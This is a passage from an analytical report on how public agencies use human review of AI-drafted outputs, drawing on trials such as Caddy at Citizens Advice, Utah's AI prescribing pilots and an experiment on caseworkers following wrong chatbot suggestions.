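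The awareness figures are shaky. A higher share of Americans (9%) than of Britons said they knew the UK government's framework, which suggests that some people ticked names that sounded familiar. A larger problem with using the survey to judge workplace rules is that it asked about documents such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which a benefits clerk has little reason to read. A clerk could know the office's own rules thoroughly and still count as unaware. Esnaashari and colleagues cite a closer measure, an earlier UK survey from 2023 in which 32% said that their workplace gave clear guidance. That figure is old by now, and it doesn't show whether staff followed the guidance.

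### Training as a condition of access

Esnaashari and colleagues recommend spreading guidance through supervisors, who knew more of the frameworks, and attaching it to the tools people use. Long Beach takes the second approach with Copilot Chat, which staff can activate only after completing training. The city doesn't require training for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an employee who skips the course can still use those tools, which offer less protection for the city's data.

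A Pennsylvania state spokesperson told Spotlight PA (2025) that all employees would have to be trained before using AI tools. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*, more than 3,000 employees now use generative AI and another 6,500 have enrolled in the required course. Enrolment figures don't show whether employees check AI output any better after the training.

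The state expanded access after a year-long pilot in which 175 employees estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes a day. It is unclear whether they subtracted the time they spent checking the output.

Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, describes training in more detail at two offices in the government of Brazil's Federal District. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other examines contracts and spending in the economic development department. Staff in both took the same 20-hour course on how language models work, how to write instructions for them, and the legal and ethical limits on their use. They removed names and case numbers before entering anything, and used AI assistants loaded with the relevant laws.

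Both offices required human review. In the health office, the employee responsible for a document reviewed it, and the head of the unit then validated it. The second office used a "Triple Review" by the drafter, the supervisor and the official who signed.

Average processing time in the health office fell from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 days in 2024, a drop of 18.2%, while the number of documents per case stayed about the same. In the second office, the average time halved from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, although the office processed 31% more cases.

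These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, so other changes could explain some or all of the gain. Gomes acknowledges that each office got new leadership and reorganised its workflow at the same time. The health office also had fewer cases, 1,581 compared with 1,752 the year before, which could shorten the queue by itself. Gomes discloses having designed the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the report behind the health office's figures.

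Two ordinary offices required review of every AI-assisted document and still got faster, which suggests that full review doesn't have to cancel out the time saved. But these cases can't establish the claim in the paper's title, that lack of training is the main barrier, because neither office tried the same tools without the course. A fairer test would give the tools to several similar offices after training staff in half of them.

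The cases also provide little evidence about accuracy. The health office reported that no AI-related problems had come up, but it may have missed errors. Gomes does not say how many mistakes the drafts contained or how many the reviewers caught.

### A say for staff in Pennsylvania

Caseworkers probably know better than a central technology office how long it takes to compare a draft with a file. In Pennsylvania, they could raise this with the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group, which meets regularly and consists of employees represented by Local 668 of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and managers from the Department of Human Services.

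In a press release, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania says that members discussed how AI could help with casework, and that the state then used their input in changes to COMPASS, its benefits system. The changes were meant to speed up applications and reduce errors in food benefits. The release gives no example of the group stopping a use of AI or changing a review rule. Staff seem to have influenced the software, but it is less clear whether they have any say over workloads or time for checking.

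### Resident data in Massachusetts

In February 2026 the Massachusetts Governor's Office promised ChatGPT to nearly 40,000 executive-branch employees (*Governor Healey Announces Massachusetts to Become First State to Deploy ChatGPT*, 2026). The Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disputed the claim to be first, because Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland and Utah already had similar tools for their staff. The dispute over residents' data is more serious, because the assistant needs the kind of information caseworkers handle, such as medical histories and tax records, to be useful to them.

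Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, defended the arrangement to the news site CommonWealth Beacon. Under the contract, OpenAI must keep the state's data in Massachusetts and may not use it to train its models. Snyder said a separate workspace for regulated health data was in development.

Managers in Massachusetts state government can't see what their employees type into ChatGPT. That may make staff more willing to experiment, but it also means managers can't routinely check whether someone has pasted in a medical record. The state logs basic activity but tells staff that it reviews the logs only if needed, through legal and administrative processes. The rule on what data staff may enter therefore depends mostly on employees following it without being checked.

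Snyder also said that a person would review AI output "in every case" before the public received it. This seems inconsistent with the state's virtual assistant for driver licensing, which answers people on the state's website and has handled more than 200,000 inquiries. Snyder may have been referring only to staff using ChatGPT.

ChatGPT is only part of the state's AI programme. The Shoestring's *Massachusetts' AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026) found at least 40 use cases in state records, but the state withheld all details of 31. For the other nine, the spaces for recording a privacy impact assessment were blank, although some of the tools process Social Security numbers or Medicaid data. Someone may have done the assessments without recording them, but the state's spokesperson didn't answer directly when asked.

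One of the nine is a tool at the Department of Transitional Assistance, which runs food benefits. Since December 2025 it has transcribed and summarised eligibility calls. The caseworker reviews the summary and can edit it before saving it to the caller's benefits record. The department had used the tool for about 400 calls by April. Callers receive a notice and can opt out. SEIU Local 509, which represents the call-centre workers, said its agreement with the department protects jobs and keeps use of the tool voluntary.

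Only the caseworker, who has just heard the call, is in a good position to correct the summary, because the department doesn't save full transcripts. If a resident later disputes the income recorded in the summary, there is no transcript to compare it with. Deleting transcripts protects privacy, but it makes the caseworker's one check much more important.

It is also unclear whether the federal government could demand the summaries. Massachusetts belongs to a coalition of 21 states fighting federal demands for detailed data on people who receive food benefits, and courts have blocked those demands twice.

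In *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*, Smith (2026) reports that state officials, asked again in October after several AI hacking incidents, maintained that the data was safe. Advocates still had concerns. The assurances about ChatGPT don't automatically extend to other systems. A call-summary pilot at MassHealth, the state's Medicaid programme, runs on the servers of the consultancy Accenture, outside the state's protected environment. For another piece of Medicaid work, The Shoestring found a draft contract that, unlike the OpenAI contract, doesn't forbid the vendor from training AI on MassHealth data, though the vendor would have to return or destroy the data when the contract ended. Staff can't make up for that gap by being careful, because the contract determines what the vendor may do with the data.

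## What does a human review step consist of?

A rule that a person must review AI output still leaves the agency to decide who reads the output, what else they see, what question they answer, how long they have, what they can do about a bad draft and what they record. An agency that makes these choices badly can follow the rule in every case and still let most errors through.

### The parts of the step

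A reviewer is useful mainly if they have information the model lacked, or can look it up quickly. The Massachusetts caseworker who edits a call summary, for example, has just heard the call. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, by the digital agency dxw, describes a three-month trial at Britain's Department for Education, where a central team of specialists answers policy questions from regional officers. The trial's AI assistant searched the guidance and drafted answers with links to specific sections. It did poorly on questions that depended on local circumstances, but it helped experts who knew those circumstances find the relevant national guidance. dxw, which worked on the trial, concluded that users must be able to recognise inaccurate answers.

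Links to the exact source passage make checking much faster. A reviewer can compare one sentence with one paragraph in a few seconds, while a link to a long manual means searching again. Links don't reveal omissions, so the reviewer still needs the original file or recording to find them. Some tools also show a confidence signal, such as a score for how likely the output is to be right. This can help direct the reviewer's attention, but it comes from the same software the reviewer is checking.

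If an agency asks only whether a draft is acceptable, reviewers may each check something different. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, divide the question into three checks for a system that rewrites medication instructions in plain language. Reviewers check whether the text keeps the meaning of the source, whether its safety information is consistent, and whether the intended patient could understand it. A draft can pass one check and fail another, as when a simplified instruction is easy to read because it omits the warning to take the tablet with food.

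In this design, reviewers can approve the text, reject it, edit it or ask for a specific revision, and they record their reasons. The log also shows which automatic signal prompted the review, which passage it concerned and who had to resolve it. The design is a good checklist, but Jerry and colleagues report no results from users, so it is not evidence that reviewers who follow it catch more errors.

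The reviewer's range of options matters when there is a queue. A clerk who can only approve or reject has to reject a whole letter to fix one wrong date, and may leave the error in. A clerk who can edit but has nobody to ask may guess at a rule they don't know. The word "approved" beside a name in the records shows only that someone clicked a button. If the agency keeps the AI draft and the version it sent, with timestamps, a supervisor can see what the reviewer changed and how long the review took.

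### Caddy, where a supervisor approves each draft

Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice on benefits, debt and energy bills in England and Wales. Trainee advisers with a difficult case used to message a supervisor and wait, and as demand grew there weren't enough supervisors, according to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. Citizens Advice staff in Greater Manchester built an assistant called Caddy to help, and later developed it further with the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. Caddy is a staff-facing tool that works inside the chat software advisers already use, and it ran on Claude as of March 2025, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy*, an account from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations. An answer goes through six steps:

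1. The client explains the problem to an adviser.
2. The adviser types a question to Caddy.
3. Caddy searches two trusted websites, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance for advisers, and drafts an answer with links.
4. A supervisor reads the draft, can write changes or extra context in a box, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down.
5. If the supervisor approves, the adviser receives the answer and the added context.
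6. The adviser explains the answer to the client, rewording it where necessary.

The supervisor knows the rules but sees the client's problem only as the adviser typed it. If the adviser forgets to mention that the client lives with a partner, the draft may be correct for a single person and the supervisor may well approve it. Stanford Justice Innovation lists vague questions as one cause of poor drafts, along with the narrow choice of sources. The adviser's rewording helps the client understand, but it comes after the supervisor's check, so nobody reviews any mistakes it introduces.

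The approval also has a regulatory purpose. UK organisations need accreditation to give immigration advice, and SCVO reports that Caddy meets this requirement because an accredited supervisor validates every response and the AI never advises anyone directly.

The main results come from *Caddy*, a summary by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In a randomised controlled trial, 80% of Caddy's responses were good enough to go to advisers without revision. Caddy and the supervisor together took about four minutes to return an answer. Advisers with access to Caddy reported confidence in their advice twice as often as those without it, and were 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. Stanford Justice Innovation describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices and gives the earlier response time as ten minutes. It calls the change a 50% reduction,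 although a fall from ten minutes to four is 60%.

The whole exchange took four minutes, so the supervisor had less than that to notice the request, read the draft and open the links. This is probably enough time to confirm a benefit rate, but it seems short for a debt case with several creditors.

The 80% figure is an approval rate, although the Stanford account also describes it as the share of Caddy's answers that were correct. A supervisor can approve a wrong answer, or edit a correct one because it is badly worded. To find out how many errors got through, someone would have to plant known errors or ask a second expert to reread the approved answers, and none of the three accounts describes such a check.

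None of them gives the number of questions, advisers or supervisors in the trial either, or reports a later evaluation. The sample size matters because the margin of error on 80% would be about eight percentage points either way with 100 questions, but about two and a half with 1,000. The trial is evidence that advisers do better with drafts and review than without Caddy, but it can't show how much the supervisor's review contributed, because no adviser received an unreviewed draft.

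Citizens Advice was already considering less review in early 2025. Some advisers wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases because waiting for a supervisor had become a bottleneck again. The team also planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor and that might eventually supply a chatbot for clients. But someone would need to recheck the stored answers whenever a benefit rate or rule changed, and each answer would still have to fit the client's question and circumstances.

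### Letters that advisers edit

The Money Advice Trust, a British charity, runs National Debtline, which advises people in debt. After a conversation, the client gets a letter that confirms the advice and lists the next steps. In *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, Joseph (2026) describes an AI model that drafts these letters. The charity and a technology company developed the model using call transcripts, client records and examples of good letters.

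Advisers tested the model in two pilots that produced over 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send without changes, and a further 47% needed small edits that took less than two to three minutes. The remaining letters, up to 8% or about 40, presumably needed more work. Joseph, the charity's director of strategy and transformation, concludes that staff must always review the output because it may contain inaccuracies or assumptions.

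These figures are a better measure of workload than of mistakes. An edit counted as small might replace a stiff phrase or correct the amount a client should offer a creditor. Sorting the edits into wording, omissions and factual errors would take little effort and would show how dangerous it is to send a letter unread. An adviser also had to read the 45% of letters that needed no changes, because nobody could know in advance which ones they were. An agency that wants to save that reading time needs a way to choose which letters people read.

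### Checking a random sample

Random sampling is the simplest method, and agencies mostly use it for review after release. A supervisor who reads 20 random replies a month gets an unbiased picture of common mistakes, because the choice doesn't depend on how the AI or the employee rated them.

Small samples often miss rare errors. Suppose one reply in a hundred contains a serious mistake. The chance that 20 random replies include none is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the supervisor would see a serious mistake in fewer than one month out of five. The supervisor would need to check about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

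America's food-assistance programme, SNAP, has one of the more thorough sampling systems in public services. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, as Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. Auditors re-examine each case file, interview the household again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits.

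Because auditors talk to the household, they can discover an unreported job that they couldn't find by rereading the file. But the process is far too slow to use on every case, and it leaves mistakes in the unsampled cases uncorrected. The sample is also drawn from households that receive benefits, so it wouldn't include someone whose application the state wrongly refused.

The agency also has to decide what result is good enough. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) cites an example from a UK government framework for testing AI, in which reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Under that threshold, nearly one output in five could be unacceptable. That may be tolerable for drafts that an employee will read anyway, but it would be a very low standard for letters that go straight to residents.

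### Sending uncertain outputs to a person

Routing uses a confidence score from the software to decide which outputs need human review. Outputs with very high scores go ahead without it, and a person reviews the rest first. UK government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers in this way. The method depends on whether the outputs with low scores are the ones with mistakes.

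Yorke tested this by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions. Yorke compared eight ways of setting up the model, such as leaving out examples or asking it to reason before answering. All eight matched the human labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time.

Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to every configuration, under which any answer with a score below 0.99 would go to a reviewer. The score was the highest probability the model assigned to any valid topic code at a chosen point in its output. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration.

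| Configuration | Flagged for review | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of unflagged answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

Under the default configuration, the rule would have sent reviewers about 240 of the roughly 365 answers that differed from the human labels. With step-by-step reasoning, it would have sent them about six of 378. An agency that made this change to its prompt could lose nearly all of its review without changing its written policy.

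When the model reasons first, the software may be taking the score from a point before the final answer, in which case the score doesn't measure confidence in that answer. Yorke doesn't claim that reasoning makes models overconfident in general, and didn't observe actual reviewers. Newer models would probably sort the questions better, but if a system routes questions by score, the agency also needs to test how the system gets that score. It should repeat the test after every change to the model or prompt.

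Even a well-made score would miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. An agency that ran the model several ways and reviewed only the questions where the runs disagreed would miss these cases. Some of the human labels may be questionable, since a question can cover two topics, but a reviewer would have to read the question to decide.

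Checking output against an outside record avoids part of this problem. In the medication system that Jerry and colleagues designed, an instruction needs human review before release if its dose or timing contradicts the patient's medication data, or if a safety warning is missing. The check does not depend on how confident the model is. However, it covers only facts stored in a structured form, and it would pass an instruction that accurately copied a wrong dose from the record.

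### Targeting likely errors

An agency can also predict which cases are likely to contain mistakes and have people review them. US states have a strong reason to try this with SNAP, because from October 2027 any state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. Many states already use statistical models to select cases. Unlike routing, this method doesn't rely on the confidence of the system that produced the output, and it can cover mistakes by caseworkers and applicants as well as by software.

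Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways to choose cases for review before payment, using audited records from 48 states and Washington, D.C. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by their risk of an error, and reviewers search selected parts of the riskiest cases. In the second, a language model compares the documents in each file with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In the third, which combines the two, reviewers check the flags in order of risk and then search the unflagged cases.

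The simulation assumed that a search of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there, while checking a flag takes five minutes. It also assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags identify real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6% threshold. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both risk scores alone and the combined method succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combined method.

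No state has tested the AI part, so these results follow from the simulation's assumptions. The ratio of seven looks particularly uncertain. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check earned and unearned income together, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for the same two checks. The longer review time makes the risk-based method look expensive. When Chohlas-Wood varied the review times and other assumptions one by one, the combined method still cost less in most jurisdictions, so the finding that it costs less is more believable than the estimate of how much less.

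The flags would miss errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as an applicant's undisclosed job. This is why flags alone left Massachusetts above the threshold but quickly brought California below it. Even among visible errors, only 64% would be corrected at the assumed rates (0.8 × 0.8). Changing which kinds of error the AI can detect raised the number of successes for flags alone from 14 to all 27.

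In the combined method, reviewers check only the flagged item, so they could miss a larger error in wages when the flag is about rent. Risk scores are based on past errors, so they may rank cases badly after a rule change introduces a new kind of error. Neither method, as simulated, would show whether the state had wrongly refused someone.

### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a system in which people review everything at first and less as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and it must block or escalate some cases, including those involving pregnancy, patients under 18 or severe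 acne.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of review, and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) adds the company's figures for patients and duration:

1. Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. This covers the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks.
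2. The AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks.
3. A physician reviews a random or other sample of at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed cases that the AI should have blocked, and the state's written approval. A severe adverse event or critical system failure sends the pilot back to full review. The company can't reduce the checks on its own, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol.

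One hundred patients is a small sample. If physicians agreed with 95 prescriptions out of 100, the long-run agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm and which a patient can stop using. The same thresholds would be much too weak for a drug that could cause heart problems, and the state says it requires more evidence as the risk rises.

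In an earlier Utah pilot, the rate of agreement between physicians and AI depended on how agreement was defined. Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and physicians reviewed every renewal in the pilot's first phase. During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed any renewal the first didn't approve, and at least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases.

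The 97% agreement rate is generous because only the rejected renewals got a second opinion, which could raise the rate but not lower it. A second look at the approved renewals might have lowered it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent evaluation. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that some disagreements were matters of clinical judgement, but it doesn't show who was right.

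The agreement rate on renewals also excludes the 28% of cases that the AI passed to a physician. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post that quotes the state's review, reports that physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. This caution means that some patients have an unnecessary appointment, which is reasonable in a new system. Utah's rules count escalation as correct operation, so that companies gain nothing by escalating less.

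In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). That answers the concern about the first phase but not the later ones. The American College of Physicians' *Joint letter to chair of Utah MLB* argues that agreement rates alone can't show that a tool is safe to use independently, and that a renewal request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition. A physician who sees the same limited information as the AI could agree with it and miss the same thing.

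Utah has since tightened one condition for leaving the first phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, which might have included very few for some drugs. It now needs 250 for each group of medications. An office that loosened review of AI-drafted letters could likewise count each type of letter separately, so that hundreds of easy renewal notices didn't lead to looser review of benefit denials.

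In the last stage of the acne pilot, physicians would leave up to nine in ten routine prescriptions unread. Patients check in weekly, and those who don't improve move to a clinician, which should catch many wrong treatments. But a patient whose rash was never acne could easily go unnoticed after giving up on the cream and cancelling the subscription.

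## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

The accounts of the Caddy trial don't show how many wrong drafts supervisors approved. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers in which the researchers planted errors in some of the AI's suggestions. Caseworkers who saw one of these wrong suggestions gave the right answer less than a fifth of the time. Overall, caseworkers still did much better with the AI than without it, because most of the suggestions were right and many of the questions were too hard for them to answer alone.

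### An experiment with planted errors

The caseworkers came from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people claim benefits. They don't decide applications, and they have to cover a dozen or more programmes, so few of them are experts in any one. They had about four years' experience on average.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. GPT-4 wrote the questions on topics where official audits often find mistakes, and experienced SNAP auditors revised them and verified the answers. The questions were deliberately hard, and random guessing would get 20% to 25% right.

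The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. OpenAI's models had written the suggestions beforehand, and the team had picked the most helpful correct one for each question and, where one was available, the most plausible wrong one. The researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100% by changing the number of wrong suggestions from 0 to 21.

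| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the suggestions they saw | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | about 63% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | about 87% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | about 98% | 76.3% |

The least accurate chatbots, which were wrong on 12 to 21 of the 45 questions, still raised caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the most accurate raised it by 27. But in all three bands of chatbot accuracy, caseworkers scored lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion. In the top band, the difference was more than 20 points.

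### Following wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones

A reviewer can follow an AI suggestion that is wrong (overreliance) or reject one that is right (underreliance). To measure both, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers. Caseworkers without suggestions got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to 72.9%, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5%.

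Wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% without suggestions to 29.7%. The paper calls this a two-thirds reduction, although it is closer to 60%.

A rough calculation suggests that the caseworkers had little ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. If they had blindly followed 56% of the suggestions and answered the other questions on their own, they would have got about 73% right with correct suggestions and 17% right with wrong ones. These figures are very close to the actual results, though real caseworkers were surely less mechanical than this.

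After the test, the caseworkers also estimated how often the chatbot had been right. Their estimates were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. Years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

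Gosciak and colleagues call their main finding on underreliance the "AI underreliance plateau". As the chatbot's accuracy rose from 53% to about 80%, caseworkers' accuracy rose with it. Above that, caseworkers fell further behind the chatbot, and above 90% they gained very little. On hard questions, caseworkers who were shown only correct suggestions still got only 65% right. If a vendor improves its model's accuracy from 90% to 98%, the answers clients receive may therefore improve little.

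The researchers consider underreliance the larger problem as chatbots improve, and attribute it to a lack of trust. That is plausible, but telling staff to trust the chatbot more would be risky. Rejecting a correct suggestion is a mistake only in hindsight, and the caseworkers had no way to know that their chatbot was one of the perfect ones. If they had accepted every suggestion, the plateau would have disappeared, but they would have had no chance of catching an error.

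### How far do the results carry over to an office?

The experiment probably understates how well a careful reviewer could catch mistakes. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or any other tool, so they couldn't check the rules. The wrong suggestions were also unusual, because the researchers picked the most plausible wrong answer they had. Caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. In the paper's main summary, just 4% of those who saw suggestions or answered alone described the material as very familiar. An eligibility officer who handles only SNAP might reject more of the wrong suggestions.

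In other respects the conditions were easier than real work. The caseworkers didn't have to think of a good question to type, and the correct suggestions were the best available. Multiple choice also makes a chatbot look better. A real chatbot that the software company Nava had built for these caseworkers got 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when answering the same questions in free text.

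Midway through the test, the researchers checked participants' attention by telling them to select a particular wrong answer, and 37% failed the check. Excluding those people barely changed the results. Including them is arguably more realistic, because benefits staff are often tired and distracted too.

Each accuracy level from 53% to 93% had only five to eight caseworkers. The general pattern is convincing, but the exact point where the plateau starts is uncertain.

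### The chatbot in real offices

Nava also tried its chatbot in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a tool that searches vetted sources, links to them, and is supposed to say it doesn't know when a question is out of scope. The evaluation team included Nava staff and several of the researchers who ran the experiment.

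About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. Offices that handle many quick enquiries used it more than those that manage cases over months.

Caseworkers had mostly sensible reasons for not using the chatbot. According to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others already knew the answer or preferred the programme's own website. The chatbot also couldn't list local shelters or hotlines. Caseworkers worried about outdated rules and wanted each answer to show when it was last updated, which would have given them something concrete to check.

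In an office, underreliance includes never opening the tool. The experiment couldn't measure this because every suggestion appeared on the screen automatically. An agency that multiplies the 27-point gain by its number of staff would badly overestimate the benefit.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40%. This appears to be a relative figure from the experiment, where average accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, or 21 percentage points. Their summary of the pilot does not include the number of wrong answers that caseworkers caught or passed on. The evidence that the tool made the work less burdensome was inconclusive because the sample was small and fewer people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short entry on the same evaluation, reports lower learning costs as a plain finding, which overstates the evidence.

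### When does an imperfect assistant help?

Whether staff do better with an assistant depends on how often it is right and on how staff respond when it isn't. Let *a* be staff accuracy without help, *b* their accuracy with a correct suggestion and *c* their accuracy with a wrong one. If the assistant is right a share *p* of the time, staff accuracy with help is

*pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Help pays when this is greater than *a*. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

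*p* > (*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*)

The results for the 35 questions give these values:

| Questions | No suggestion (*a*) | Correct suggestion (*b*) | Wrong suggestion (*c*) | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

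On hard questions, even an assistant that is usually wrong would help, because caseworkers got only 22% right on their own. On easy questions, the assistant has to be right more than four times out of five to avoid lowering their accuracy. With an assistant that is right 85% of the time, accuracy would rise to about 60% on hard questions, but only from 75% to 77% on easy ones. If the assistant were right 76% of the time, which was the free-text accuracy of Nava's chatbot, caseworkers would do slightly worse on easy questions than with no assistant.

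A real assistant is probably right more often on easy questions than on average, so easy questions are less dangerous than this comparison suggests. An agency should therefore measure the assistant's accuracy separately for easy and hard questions before it applies the formula. About a third of the 89 questions in the experiment counted as easy, and only four of those ever appeared with a wrong suggestion.

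The 81% figure is uncertain because it is based on those four questions. In some of the researchers' statistical models, the gain from a correct suggestion on easy questions could also have been due to chance. If the true gain were zero, the break-even point would be 100%, and an assistant could only do harm on such questions.

The researchers classified questions as easy or hard by how well the caseworkers without suggestions had done, and each question had only about 16 such answers on average. A question those caseworkers got right by luck was more likely to count as easy, which also makes *a* too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones. If the real values of *a* were 70% and 30%, for example, the break-even points would be 72% and 31%. The difference between easy and hard questions would shrink but not disappear.

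The formula also gives every mistake the same weight. If an assistant keeps repeating a wrong answer that makes eligible people give up on applying, an agency could reasonably demand much more than break-even.

This is a reason to offer help where staff struggle and to be careful where they already do well. A benefits office might turn the assistant on for unusual deductions and leave it off for the questions that staff answer correctly every day. Agencies tend to start with routine questions because these look safest. The assistant may well be most accurate on them, but wrong suggestions can also reduce staff accuracy the most there, because staff would usually answer correctly without help.

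### How many errors get through?

A simpler calculation gives the number of AI errors that reach the public:

errors released = volume × error rate × share missed

Suppose an office answers 10,000 questions a month with an assistant that is wrong 15% of the time. The assistant makes 1,500 wrong suggestions a month. If staff fail to correct 81.5% of them, as in the experiment, they correct about 280 and send out about 1,220 wrong answers.

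Halving the error rate or halving the share of errors that reviewers miss would each halve the number of missed errors. Tripling the volume would more than cancel out either improvement. This is easy to overlook when an agency adds a successful tool to more offices, where more errors can reach the public even if the assistant and the reviewers perform as well as before.

The formula leaves out correct suggestions that staff reject. In the experiment, caseworkers gave a wrong answer 27.1% of the time after a correct suggestion. In the same imaginary office, that would add about 2,300 wrong answers, for a total of roughly 3,500. Without the assistant, staff would give about 6,200. Staff fail to correct most of the AI's errors, and underreliance causes more wrong answers than overreliance, but clients are still much better off with the assistant. An ordinary office would give far fewer wrong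 answers, because the experiment's 35 questions were mostly hard, but an agency could do the same calculation with its own figures.

Few agencies know what share of the AI's mistakes their reviewers miss. They could estimate it by planting known errors in the drafts reviewers check, then holding back any approved drafts that still contain them. If reviewers missed 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 60%, give or take about 14 points. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, because staff who catch a misspelt name every time may still miss an outdated income limit.

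An agency also can't assume that reviewers will keep missing the same share of errors as the assistant improves. Reviewers who haven't seen an error for weeks may stop looking for one. The caseworkers in the experiment didn't trust better chatbots noticeably more, but they took a single test of 45 questions, which is far too short to show whether people grow complacent.

### What should the reviewer see?

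The caseworkers saw the chatbot's conclusion, and many followed it. A reviewer might do better seeing only the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. A separate AI system helped by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict.

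The AI system was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. This worked because the system's confidence scores were fairly accurate, unlike some of those in Yorke's test.

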